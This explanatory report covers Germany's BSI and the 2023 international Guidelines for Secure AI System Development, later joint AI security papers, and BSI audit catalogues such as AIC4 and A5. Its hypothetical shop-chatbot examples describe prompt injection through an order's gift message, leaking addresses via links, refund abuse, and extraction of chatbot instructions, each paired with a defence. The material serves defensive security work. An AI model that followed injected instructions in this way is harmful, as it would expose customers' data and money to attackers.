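# Germany's BSI and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

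## What the BSI endorsed in November 2023

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Founded in 1991 and based in Bonn, it has about 1,700 staff and answers to the Federal Ministry of the Interior. It defends the federal government's networks, tests and certifies IT products, warns the public of malware and security holes, and writes security standards. In 2019 it added a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence. According to the BSI's overview page *Artificial Intelligence*, the centre coordinates the criteria, methods and tools that auditors need to examine AI systems. The BSI divides its work on AI security into three fields: attacks on AI systems, AI as a tool of defence, and attacks that use AI. The document it signed in 2023 belongs to the first field.

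### The publication and its signatories

The BSI endorsed the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on 27 November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work. Another 21 agencies and ministries joined them, for a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes also contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines appeared less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park.

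Britain's NCSC announced in its press release *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* that the partners would "endorse and co-seal" the text. An agency co-seals a document led by others by adding its name and seal to show that it supports the content. The NCSC also announced a launch event with 100 guests and a panel that would include a German cybersecurity agency. It did not name the agency, but the BSI is the only German signatory.

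It is hard to tell how much of the text the BSI contributed, because the document does not attribute passages to particular partners. Its reading list includes three BSI publications, so the lead authors at least knew the agency's work. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a set of slides by one of the BSI's AI specialists, lists the guidelines first among the agency's joint publications but names the NCSC and CISA as the leads. Some German coverage was less careful. *Cybersecurity authorities publish AI guidelines*, a blog post by the training company Haufe Akademie, credited the BSI with publishing "the BSI guidelines" and listed Amazon among the companies that helped, although Amazon does not appear in the acknowledgements.

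Sources differ by a day on the release date. CISA released its announcement on Sunday 26 November, and Satter and Bartz reported for Reuters, in *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, that the countries unveiled the agreement that day. The NCSC and the US National Security Agency dated their releases Monday 27 November. The time difference probably explains this, because the first hours of Monday in London are Sunday evening in Washington.

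The lists of signatories also differ for mundane reasons. The NCSC's press release left out Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which reduced the total to 22. Computerworld Norway's *US, UK, Japan, and other major powers sign AI security accord* gave the same figure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which republished the full text on its website, merged Estonia's two bodies into a single entry. Every official list gives the BSI as Germany's only signatory. China was not a party, although it had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park a few weeks earlier.

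### What counts as AI, and who answers for it

The agencies use "AI" to mean only machine learning. The guidelines cover applications that contain a model that lets a computer recognise patterns in data without explicitly programmed rules, and that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. They don't cover a program that refuses every refund after thirty days because a programmer wrote that rule. The BSI's own definition of AI is wider and includes machine reasoning and robotics. Within machine learning, the scope of the guidelines is broad. CISA stressed that they apply to all types of AI system, not just frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. They therefore cover a bank's fraud filter as well as a large language model.

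The restriction makes sense given the attacks the agencies had in mind. They use "adversarial machine learning" to mean attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to machine-learning systems, including the hardware, software, workflows and supply chains behind them. An attacker may want to degrade a model's performance, make it perform actions the user isn't authorised to take, or extract sensitive information from it. One method the agencies name is prompt injection, in which the attacker feeds a language model text that makes it act against its operator's instructions. The other is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or user feedback so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Ordinary defences such as patches and firewalls do little against either method, because the attack arrives through channels the system must keep open to work.

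The guidelines assign responsibility for dealing with these attacks by starting with a simple division between provider and user. The provider curates the data and develops, deploys and maintains the system, while the user supplies inputs and receives outputs. NCSC and CISA concede that fewer and fewer products fit this division, since providers increasingly build other companies' models, data and services into their own. They say that whoever provides an AI component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. They reason that those users, even when they are companies, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the component's risks.

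The provider should build in protections from the start where it can and take responsibility for its customers' security, a principle known as secure by design. It should also make the safest setting the default, which is called secure by default. Where a risk remains, it should tell users which risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

JD Supra's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, a law firm's commentary, linked this rule to US policy at the time. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy also aimed to move responsibility for software security from users to producers, and called for a law to stop software companies from disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities. The guidelines share this aim, but they say only that a provider "should" take responsibility, and they give customers no legal claim against one that doesn't.

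### The four parts, worked through on a chatbot

The seventeen recommendations follow a system through design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. For example, an online shop might want a chatbot to answer its customers. Rather than training its own model, it rents one from an outside company and reaches it through an API, an interface through which one program calls another. It also lets the chatbot look up orders in its database. The shop is then a user of the outside company's model and a provider to its own customers. The agencies aimed the document primarily at providers like this, who work with hosted models or external APIs.

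**Secure design** begins before any code is written. Managers and developers should know the threats, and the organisation should assess how a compromised or unexpectedly behaving AI component would affect its users, itself and wider society. It should also be confident that AI suits the task. When choosing a model, it should consider whether to train, adapt or rent one, how well anyone can interpret its outputs, and where its training data came from. The agencies note that a simpler and more transparent model may be preferable to a large one that is hard to interpret.

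The obvious threat to the shop is a customer who types an instruction to show somebody else's order. A less obvious one is an instruction hidden in an order's gift message, which the chatbot will read when it looks that order up. The guidelines offer a way to limit the damage from prompt injection but no cure for it, and they mention it by name only in the introduction. If an AI component can trigger actions, the provider should restrict those actions and give the component access only to what the task needs. The shop would therefore let the chatbot read orders but not change them, and would have the database, not the model, check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, so that a successful injection would gain an attacker little. The shop should also examine the model company's security before signing a contract, and control which customer data leave its systems through the API.

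For **secure development**, the agencies say providers should hold their suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, keep track of models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore a known good state after an attack. Providers should document where training data came from, what the system is for, and how it might fail. The agencies suggest model cards and software bills of materials (lists of a product's components) for this. They also ask providers to manage technical debt, the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later, which they expect to be high in AI because development is fast and there are few settled protocols.

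The shop has no training data of its own to describe, but it should document every version of its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, along with the version of the rented model. It should protect the chat logs as sensitive data because they will contain names, addresses and complaints. If the chatbot has become essential to customer service, the shop should have an alternative ready in case the model company stops meeting its security criteria.

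**Secure deployment** covers the infrastructure, the model and the release. Attackers can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training, or reconstruct it by sending it many queries. The agencies recommend access controls, checks on the query interface, and cryptographic hashes or signatures that let others verify that a model file is genuine. Providers should assume that some incidents will happen and plan for them, and should give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. They should release a system only after a security evaluation such as benchmarking or red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

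Because the shop rents the model, only the model company can protect the weights. The shop has to guard its access keys, watch for suspicious patterns of queries, and have testers try to extract other people's orders before the chatbot goes live. It should also tell customers where the chatbot is likely to fail and whether anyone stores or reuses their messages.

**Secure operation and maintenance** covers the period after deployment. Providers should watch for sudden and gradual changes in a system's behaviour, and log its inputs as far as data protection law allows. Updates should install automatically by default. But a change to the data, the model or a prompt can change how the whole system behaves, so the agencies advise testing a major update as if it were a new version. Providers should also allow security researchers to look for vulnerabilities and report them, and should share what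 they learn.

The shop depends most on its supplier at this stage. If the model company replaces the model behind the API overnight, protections that worked in last month's tests may no longer work. The guidelines recommend that the supplier offer preview access and versioned APIs so that customers can test the new model before switching. A careful shop would ask for both in its contract.

### Familiar advice, and its limits

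The strongest complaint at the time was that much of the guidance was old. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions", gave technical debt as an example of a long-held precept, and judged the twenty pages to be the barest outline of what a technology manager needs. The headings support the complaint, since only four of the seventeen mention AI or an AI model and the rest could appear in a manual for any software.

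The agencies aligned the guidelines with existing guidance on secure software, and the US National Security Agency, in NSA (2023), advised that they do not replace general security practice. The guidelines extend established routines to new kinds of attack, and this advice is more specific than the headings suggest. Engineers had long known not to run untrusted code, but a team that downloads a model's weights may not think of them as code. The guidelines advise isolating and scanning such files, because loading one can let an attacker run commands on the machine. The advice to check user feedback before a model learns from it has no real counterpart in older manuals. SiliconANGLE's reviewer also praised the document's treatment of AI supply chains and thought it a good basis for a company's own security playbook.

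A better objection is that nobody can measure compliance. A provider should apply "appropriate" controls and carry out "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, but the guidelines include no test or pass mark for either. Two providers could both claim to follow the guidelines after doing very different amounts of work.

The guidelines expressly exclude tests for safety and fairness, although the agencies regard cybersecurity as a precondition for both. They apply if the shop's chatbot reveals a stranger's address, but offer little help if it invents a returns policy or gives worse service to customers who write poor German. They contain no recommendations on bias in models or on ways for consumers to identify AI-generated material, although one startup executive told SiliconANGLE that they addressed both.

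### What the signature obliged

Signing the guidelines did not legally oblige the BSI to do anything. The document "recommends" guidelines and "suggests" considerations, and it contains no deadlines, reporting requirements, penalties or tasks for the agencies that signed it. Its advice is for providers. The definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the BSI would be one only if it put an AI system into service under its own name, and even then it would only be receiving advice. Satter and Bartz described the agreement in their Reuters report as non-binding. American officials used stronger language at the launch. In CISA's press release its director, Jen Easterly, spoke of a "collective commitment" by governments, and Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke of a "historic agreement".

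In the disclaimer, the agencies provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for loss, injury or damage from its use, except where the law requires it. They also state that the document does not endorse any outside organisation, product or service. If our shop followed every recommendation and still lost its customers' data, the guidelines would give it no claim against the BSI, and it could not present its chatbot as BSI-approved.

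The one promise that agencies made alongside the guidelines came from the NCSC and CISA, not the BSI. In the NCSC's launch post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W wrote that the two agencies commit to reviewing the guidelines regularly, and invited feedback on how organisations had put them into practice.

The guidelines do not appear to have a second edition. The copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website gives 27 November 2023 as the date of both first publication and last update. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has since developed a voluntary code of practice from the guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* described a plan to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard.

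The result, EN 304 223, came out in December 2025, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) names both the guidelines and the British code as the standard's foundations. The standard contains 13 principles in five phases, according to HTN's *New ETSI standard outlines baseline cyber security requirements for AI models* (2026). Four of the phases match the parts of the 2023 guidelines. The fifth, secure end of life, expands on half a sentence about decommissioning in the guidelines. ETSI says the standard also addresses indirect prompt injection, the trick with the gift message. The BSI lists ETSI among the bodies working on AI security to which it contributes expertise, but that general statement does not establish that it contributed to this standard.

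## Guidance the BSI wrote with foreign agencies after 2023

In November 2025 Markus Kühn of the BSI gave a talk in Linz, Austria, on the agency's work with foreign partners. Kühn's slides list seven joint publications on AI: the 2023 guidelines and six papers from 2024 and 2025.

The slides also show how few people do this work. Since 2021, the BSI has had an office on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, with about 30 staff. It houses two AI units, one for the security of AI systems and one for assessment methods and consumer protection. Other BSI teams also work on AI, but the 30 people in Saarbrücken are less than 2% of the agency's staff. A group that small gains a lot from sharing the writing with other agencies. Kühn ended by asking for more cooperation through joint papers, workshops at partner agencies and perhaps guest placements.

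### Papers for users, programmers and factories

The 2023 guidelines addressed providers. *Engaging with AI* (2024), led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, was written for organisations that use AI systems, and covered the main threats to them and possible countermeasures. The two texts complement each other because a provider that follows the 2023 guidelines tells its customers which risks remain, and the customers then need to know what to do about them.

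Also in 2024, the BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI published recommendations on AI coding assistants for managers and developers. These assistants are language models that write part of a program's source code, often through a plug-in in the programmer's editor. The recommendations cover the benefits, the risks and concrete ways to reduce them. This widened the subject beyond the 2023 guidelines, which cover software that contains a model, because a coding assistant can also affect software that contains none. If the online shop from the previous section uses an assistant to write its checkout page, a security hole in the suggested code ends up in an ordinary web page.

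ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) has the clearest tie to the 2023 guidelines. ANSSI published it in February for the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the BSI co-signed it along with agencies from 17 other countries. In the introduction, the agencies say they are "building on" the guidelines, and Kühn's slide also lists the guidelines as the paper's basis. No American agency signed the paper, although CISA had co-led work on the guidelines.

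The Paris paper recommends that an organisation judge how sensitive its planned use of AI is and match the system's complexity and autonomy to that sensitivity. It covers poisoning, the theft of models or data, and evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that the system gets it wrong. The risk scenarios also include failures that don't involve an attacker. Staff may trust an automated process too much to notice odd behaviour, or an organisation may rely on AI for so long that nobody can do the job when the system breaks. The checklist therefore recommends a fallback mode without AI. It also recommends that customers ask about a supplier's financial health and whether they could realistically leave that supplier.

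A manager can answer questions like these, which makes the paper easier to apply than the 2023 advice to use "appropriate" controls. But the paper doesn't say how well a control must work, so a company can tick the box for filters that detect malicious instructions even if its filter misses half of them. The agencies seem to have recognized this problem, since they also asked policy-makers to support security evaluation and certification based on shared standards.

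Kühn's list also includes principles for the secure integration of AI in industrial IT, the computers that run machinery, such as in factories and power plants. The slide gives only the title and the year, 2025. According to ANSSI's paper, industrial systems act directly on the physical world, which is a reason to treat this field separately. The kind of injected instruction that makes the shop's chatbot reveal an address could open a valve in a waterworks.

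### Zero trust for language models

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), the second joint AI paper by the BSI and ANSSI, applies zero trust, an established idea from network security, to large language models (LLMs). The agencies wrote it for system architects, operators and public authorities. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates it to 11 August 2025.

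In a traditional network, a user who has passed the firewall and logged in can often reach a great deal, and so can a thief with that user's password. Under zero trust, the designer assumes that an attacker is already inside and gives every person, device and program only the rights it needs. *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice from NKCS, a German federal cybersecurity centre, traces this approach to the maxim "assume breach".

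Zero trust suits language models because they process instructions and data as one stream of text, so a login screen does not stop prompt injection. A designer who applies zero trust treats the model as a component that an attacker may already control, and has other parts of the system check its requests.

The paper's six principles are meant to reduce the risk of evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. They concern the application around the model and leave the choice of technology open. The table applies them to the online shop, whose chatbot can now issue refunds. The examples do not come from the paper.

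| Principle | What could go wrong at the shop | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The chatbot uses one master account, and a customer talks it into refunding a stranger's order to the wrong card. | The refund system checks the logged-in customer's rights itself and pays only to the original card. |
| Input and output restrictions | A hidden instruction makes the chatbot put a customer's address into a web link that leads to the attacker's server. | A filter removes every link that does not lead to the shop's own website. |
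| Sandboxing | The chatbot writes a small program to add up a refund, and an attacker gets it to write one that reads passwords. | The program runs in an isolated environment that has no passwords and no internet access. |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | An attacker collects hundreds of small refunds overnight. | The shop logs each refund, sets an alarm for unusual numbers and can switch off the chatbot's refund rights at once. |
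| Threat intelligence | A new trick for getting round a model's rules spreads online, and the shop's tests do not include it. | Someone follows the warnings of agencies and researchers and adds new attacks to the tests. |
| Awareness | An employee approves whatever refund the chatbot proposes. | The shop trains staff to check the order itself and not the chatbot's summary of it. |

Much of this extends the 2023 guidelines, which told providers to restrict the actions a model can trigger. The first three principles develop that recommendation in more detail. The larger change is that under zero trust, designers plan as if an attack on the model has already succeeded, whereas in 2023 the agencies asked providers to limit the damage if one did.

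According to Kühn's summary, the BSI and ANSSI also consider blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advise against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. ANSSI's web summary of *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) is narrower. It calls for human supervision of critical decisions, along with limited access rights and transparent decision-making.

If an employee has to approve every refund, the chatbot saves the shop little work. If only critical refunds need approval, somebody has to decide which ones are critical, and the shop will be tempted to count few of them as critical. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an employee who approves 400 refunds a day will read few of them closely. The agencies had already warned in the Paris paper that poorly trained staff rely too much on automation. So the shop would need the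 technical limits even with an employee approving refunds.

### An ingredient list for AI systems

In 2023, the agencies suggested forms of documentation such as the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software as a food label lists ingredients. When researchers find a security flaw in a widely used software library, a company with SBOMs can look up which of its products use that library. The 2023 guidelines did not specify what an SBOM for an AI system should include.

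The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, took up that question. In June 2025, it presented the concept of an SBOM for AI in a paper that the BSI announced as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The detailed list by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed on 12 May 2026. This time the BSI led the work jointly with Italy's cybersecurity agency ACN, rather than only co-signing. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI congratulated both on negotiating the result.

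The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. One cluster describes the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model records, among other things:

- its name, version and producer
- its abilities, its known weaknesses and the earlier model it derives from
- its architecture, training methods and licence
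- a hash for verifying the model file.

The entry for a dataset records where the data came from and how the creator collected it, for instance by crawling the web or under a commercial agreement. It also records whether the data includes personal details or copyrighted material. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company could search its SBOMs for every model trained on it.

The shop could easily fill in part of such a list. It knows the name and version of the model it rents, how customers' messages reach the outside company, and which filters it uses against prompt injection. But it does not have the model file, so it cannot compute the hash, and the G7 document advises entering "unknown" in this case. The shop will also lack details about the training data unless the model company publishes them. The list will therefore be less complete for companies that rent models than for those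 that build their own, although the 2023 guidelines were aimed mainly at companies that rent. An "unknown" still has some use, since it shows a buyer what to ask the supplier.

The working group lists the 2023 guidelines as one of its three references, so their connection to the SBOM for AI is documented. The BSI's 2024 white paper on the transparency of AI systems probably influenced it too. Kühn's slide on the G7 project quotes the BSI's definition of transparency as information about a system's whole life cycle and its ecosystem, which describes the SBOM for AI at least as well as anything in the guidelines does.

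The list has no element for how autonomously a system makes decisions. The group considered one and agreed that it could help to estimate the damage from a successful attack, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The omission is surprising because the BSI and ANSSI had given advice on autonomy in 2025. The list also has no element for the system prompt, although the 2023 guidelines told providers to keep track of prompts. Two chatbots that share a model but have very different instructions could therefore look almost the same when described using the list.

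The working group states that the listed elements are not mandatory and do not create a standard. It also states that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself. To make it useful, a company has to connect it to vulnerability scanners and published security warnings.

The BSI also put its name to two documents about SBOMs for software in general, both from CISA: *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025) and *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The second came out on 29 July 2026 and replaced an American list from 2021. It also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). The G7 group intended its elements to supplement the general ones, so a company following both would start with the general list.

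### AI agents, and papers without the BSI

The zero-trust paper is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". Agentic systems, or AI agents, use a model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often with access to other software. The BSI does not appear to have published a follow-up paper about them with a foreign partner. ANSSI's list of joint publications, whose newest entry dates from 27 May 2026, contains none.

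In Germany, the BSI has been working on security criteria and best practices for AI agents, according to a BSI spokesperson in osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*. The headline implies that the guidance already existed, but the spokesperson said only that the agency was working on it.

Six other agencies published first. CISA (2026) announced their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, and New Zealand's NCSC lists all six. They come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and covers the risks from an agent's components, its connections to other systems and its own behaviour.

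No agency from outside the alliance took part, so the BSI's absence does not indicate that it disagreed. Two earlier joint papers, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) and *AI Data Security* (2025), are also missing from Kühn's slides. This suggests that the BSI did not join those either, though the slides may be incomplete. No American agency joined the BSI on the Paris paper, while two took part in the guidance on agents without the BSI.

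### How visibly the BSI used the 2023 text

The BSI rarely mentioned the guidelines in its own publications. In spring 2024, a few months after the BSI signed them, Matthias Heck and Raphael Zimmer, the heads of its two AI units, wrote about AI security in the agency's magazine, *Mit Sicherheit* (2024). They described kits that let people without much technical knowledge assemble a chatbot from ready-made parts, and warned that users can usually extract the chatbot's instructions and stored documents, even if the instructions forbid it to reveal them. The guidelines were an obvious source to recommend here, but Heck and Zimmer recommended the BSI's own publication on generative AI. They also cited an analysis by Britain's NCSC of how AI would change cyberattacks, but not the guidelines, whose development the NCSC had led.

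The 2025 version of the BSI's English web page on AI does not name the guidelines either, although it describes the Franco-German paper on coding assistants. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* does mention, in one sentence, that the agency co-signed a paper on AI security in November 2023.

These omissions prove very little. The magazine article is two pages long and has only three links. The web page also leaves out *Engaging with AI*, so its editors may have preferred papers that the BSI wrote or co-wrote over those led by others. Engineers can also follow advice without citing it. The existing references are weak evidence too. Kühn's slides show that the BSI still counted the guidelines among its joint publications in 2025, but not that the guidelines changed how anyone at the agency worked.

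## The BSI's own test criteria for AI systems

The 2023 guidelines contain no compliance test, but the BSI had started writing test criteria for AI systems well before it signed the guidelines. Its later catalogues continue that work, and the EU's AI Act is a better explanation for them than the BSI's decision to sign.

### Work that began before the signature

The BSI founded its AI centre in 2019 because the standards for ordinary software do not transfer directly to AI systems. An auditor can search a tax program for the line of code that produces a wrong result, but a neural network has no such line. In mid-2019, the BSI began working on requirements for AI in transport with the association of the TÜV companies, which are known in Germany for regular car inspections. Software that recognises traffic signs, for example, has to work in bad weather and when the sign or the camera is dirty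 or damaged. The two organisations and a Fraunhofer research institute also hold a yearly workshop on how far AI systems can be audited, which led to white papers in 2021 and 2022.

The centre's first result was the BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, which came out on 2 February 2021, almost three years before the guidelines.

In the spring of 2023, the BSI published two informational documents that contained no audit criteria. *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, published in April, shows developers how attacks on AI work in practice and how they might defend against them. The second, published in May, was the BSI's first paper on the opportunities and risks of large language models, written for companies and public authorities considering using them. Later editions of that paper also cover image and video generators, and the BSI intends to add further kinds,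 such as audio generators.

The three BSI publications on the guidelines' reading list must also be older than the guidelines, so any influence at this stage would have run from the BSI's work to the guidelines.

### How an AIC4 audit works

AIC4 extends an older BSI catalogue, C5, which contains minimum requirements for every kind of cloud service. AIC4 adds only what is specific to machine learning. The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* gives the example of risk management, which C5 requires providers to do systematically and AIC4 extends to attacks specific to AI. A customer therefore usually needs two audit reports, one for each catalogue. The audit firm KPMG tells its clients that they can have an AIC4 audit only if they hold a valid C5 attestation, but the BSI would in principle allow a comparable cloud catalogue in place of C5.

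Mock, Schmitz and colleagues (2021) at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS listed all the AI-specific criteria in *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Microsoft-sponsored comparison of AI standards. The list has 39 criteria in seven areas.

| Area | Criteria | One thing the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | 7 | Attack its own model with manipulated training data and inputs |
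| Performance and functionality | 10 | Set performance goals that suit the application, and monitor them |
| Reliability | 6 | Log requests to the model and keep backups of model and data |
| Data quality | 6 | Define quality requirements for its data and check the data against them |
| Data management | 4 | Document where its data came from |
| Explainability | 2 | Work out how far users need explanations of the service's decisions |
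| Bias | 4 | Test the service and its data regularly for critical bias |

The last area, bias, is covered only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions. If a chatbot served customers badly when they wrote poor German, AIC4 would cover the problem only if it also made the service less secure.

The provider chooses an auditor, who examines the provider's processes and safeguards against the criteria and records the results in a report. The customer then asks the provider for the report and decides whether the service is secure enough for its intended use. The BSI recommends that customers ask again regularly, for instance every year.

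The BSI only writes the criteria. It does not choose or recommend auditors, and nobody has to notify it of an audit or send it the report. Providers that meet the criteria do not receive a certificate, although KPMG's page offers help with "obtaining AIC4 certification".

This arrangement fits poorly with the 2023 guidelines, in which the agencies wanted providers, not customers, to be responsible for security. An AIC4 report shows customers the provider's safeguards, but the BSI tells customers to analyse the report in depth themselves and leaves them to bear any remaining risk. A large bank has specialists for this, while the online shop from the earlier examples would probably read only the auditor's overall opinion.

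### From a demand to a piece of evidence

The 2023 guidelines ask providers to document where their training data came from. AIC4, which predates them, has a criterion for the same thing that an auditor can check, called "Traceability of Data Sources". A companion criterion requires the provider to assess how credible those sources are.

Suppose that the company whose model the shop rents orders an AIC4 audit. The catalogue does not dictate the auditor's steps, but the auditor might start by reading the company's written procedure for acquiring data and asking for its register of datasets. The auditor would then pick twenty entries and ask for documents proving each one's origin, such as a purchase contract, a licence or the log of a web crawl. An engineer's recollection would not be enough. Finally, the auditor would take a recent training run and check that every dataset used in it appears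 in the register.

C5 allows two types of audit: type 1, in which the auditor judges whether safeguards are well designed on a particular date, and type 2, in which the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months. AIC4 allows similar audits. In a type 2 audit, the auditor would look at register entries from different months to see whether staff kept the register up to date or wrote the entries the week before the audit.

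A provider can pass all of this with poisoned data. The auditor confirms that the provider knows where a dataset came from and has considered whether to trust the source, but an attacker may have tampered with a dataset whose paperwork is in order. Other criteria partly close this gap by requiring the provider to check the quality of its data and test how its learning process copes with manipulated training data. However, Mock and colleagues point out that the BSI does not set metrics or target values. The provider sets its own standards, and the auditor checks whether it meets them.

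The BSI has since tried to make data quality more measurable. heise online's *Data quality* describes QUAIDAL, a draft catalogue for training data with ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods for assessing them. Developers can use them to check, for example, whether a dataset covers rare cases or leaves out some groups. The BSI also published the draft in machine-readable form, so companies can build the checks into their own tools. Auditors can ask for QUAIDAL measurements, but they still need thresholds to decide whether a developer passes or fails.

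### Criteria for banks, public authorities and AI in general

The BSI wrote AIC4 for services based on standard machine-learning methods, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The catalogue does not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although chatbot developers now rely heavily on that method. On its AIC4 page, the BSI promises to address such gaps when it revises the catalogue, but it also says there that it has decided not to update the current version, because international work on test criteria is still moving quickly. On its general AI page, however, the BSI describes the criteria as regularly revised.

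The BSI has published criteria for particular industries instead of a new AIC4. It released process guidelines for AI in the automotive industry in January 2025 and the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) on 2 June 2025. The catalogue is in English because the BSI wrote it to help banks and insurers throughout the EU implement the AI Act.

The finance catalogue is much larger than AIC4. It has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine. A bank does not have to apply every criterion to every system, because it first fills in a questionnaire about the system and adapts the test to the answers. It can then assess itself or bring in an external auditor, according to a summary of the same title by iason, another consultancy.

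The finance catalogue also combines document audits with technical tests, and the BSI suggests methods and tools for both. For a filter that detects fraudulent payments, an auditor might read the bank's records of how it trained the filter, and a technical tester might send the filter altered payments to see which ones get through. AIC4 also requires providers to test their models, but the finance catalogue gives testers more guidance.

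The BSI was planning this catalogue by 2023, when it advertised a contract in the tender notice *Projekt 587 TP 1* to draw up and try out test criteria for AI in finance. Such a project takes time to prepare, so the idea may well predate the BSI's signing of the guidelines.

A second catalogue covers generative AI in the federal administration. The security company usd describes both in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025). The second is a non-binding guide for public authorities that covers an AI system from development to decommissioning. Under it, public authorities should analyse risks, keep documentation and review their systems regularly. usd thinks organisations in other industries could use either catalogue.

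The BSI's most ambitious attempt so far is the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. The BSI published a draft in German in the summer of 2026, with comments open until 31 August, and does not appear to have published a final version since. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the BSI wrote the framework for everyone who develops, operates or oversees AI systems, which includes far more organisations than the cloud providers covered by AIC4.

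The first set of A5 criteria forms a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use. The word "module" suggests that the BSI will add others for particular technologies or industries. A bank and a hospital would then share the same basic audit, and each would add the modules it needs. A5 would also be easier to keep current than AIC4, since the BSI could add a module on a new technique without rewriting the rest.

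The BSI based A5's audit method on ISAE 3000, as it had done with C5. *ISAE 3000*, an introduction by the audit firm BDO, explains that this international standard covers assurance work outside financial reporting, from data protection to supply chains. The standard governs how an auditor plans the work, collects evidence and words the conclusion. It contains nothing about AI, so the BSI has to supply the criteria, and an ISAE 3000 report on a chatbot can only be as demanding as those criteria. The practical advantage is that audit firms already know the procedure from C5.

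AIC4 predates the 2023 guidelines, so it cannot cite them. The BSI's announcement of the finance catalogue mentions the AI Act but not the guidelines, and usd also connects the administration catalogue and A5 with the AI Act. Short announcements rarely list sources, so the catalogues may still cite the guidelines. But the BSI has not advertised any of them as a way to implement the guidelines.

### European standards

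The guidelines' influence is clearer in ETSI's standard EN 304 223, but the BSI's role in that standard remains uncertain. The BSI contributes expertise to several bodies, including ETSI, the German standards institute DIN and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA.

In March 2026, the BSI sent the Bundestag a written statement on the German bill to implement the AI Act. *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026) describes the BSI's part in developing European guidelines, technical specifications and harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of AI. Companies can follow harmonised standards to show that they comply with an EU law. The statement does not mention EN 304 223 or the 2023 guidelines.

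### How much the catalogues leave to companies

Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, objected in 2025 that the finance and administration catalogues place a great deal of responsibility on companies because they do not define specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. Her employer sells help with these tasks, so it benefits if companies find the catalogues hard to use. Her objection about methods seems too strong, since the BSI suggests methods and tools for finance. Her objection about thresholds is harder to answer, and Mock and colleagues had already raised it about AIC4.

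The explainability criteria in AIC4 leave much to the provider's discretion. The provider analyses whether its service needs to explain its decisions, and must take measures only if it finds that it does. A company could therefore conclude that its chatbot need not explain why it refused a refund, and take no measures. The BSI concedes that providers' own decisions largely shape these criteria. It therefore requires the report to record the need that the provider identified, the measures the provider took and their limits, so that a customer can disagree.

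There are good reasons not to set a pass mark. Mock and colleagues note that metrics and target values usually suit only one class of uses. An error rate tolerable in a chatbot that recommends shoes would be alarming in a system that reads X-rays. The BSI adds that researchers have not yet settled how far robustness or explainability can be audited. In a 2025 white paper, it warned that methods for explaining an AI system's decision after the fact have flaws that make their use in official assessments questionable. A fixed threshold based on such a method would look precise but mean little. These reasons are much weaker for simpler matters. The BSI could require providers to test for prompt injection before every major update, or to keep logs for a minimum number of months, without further research.

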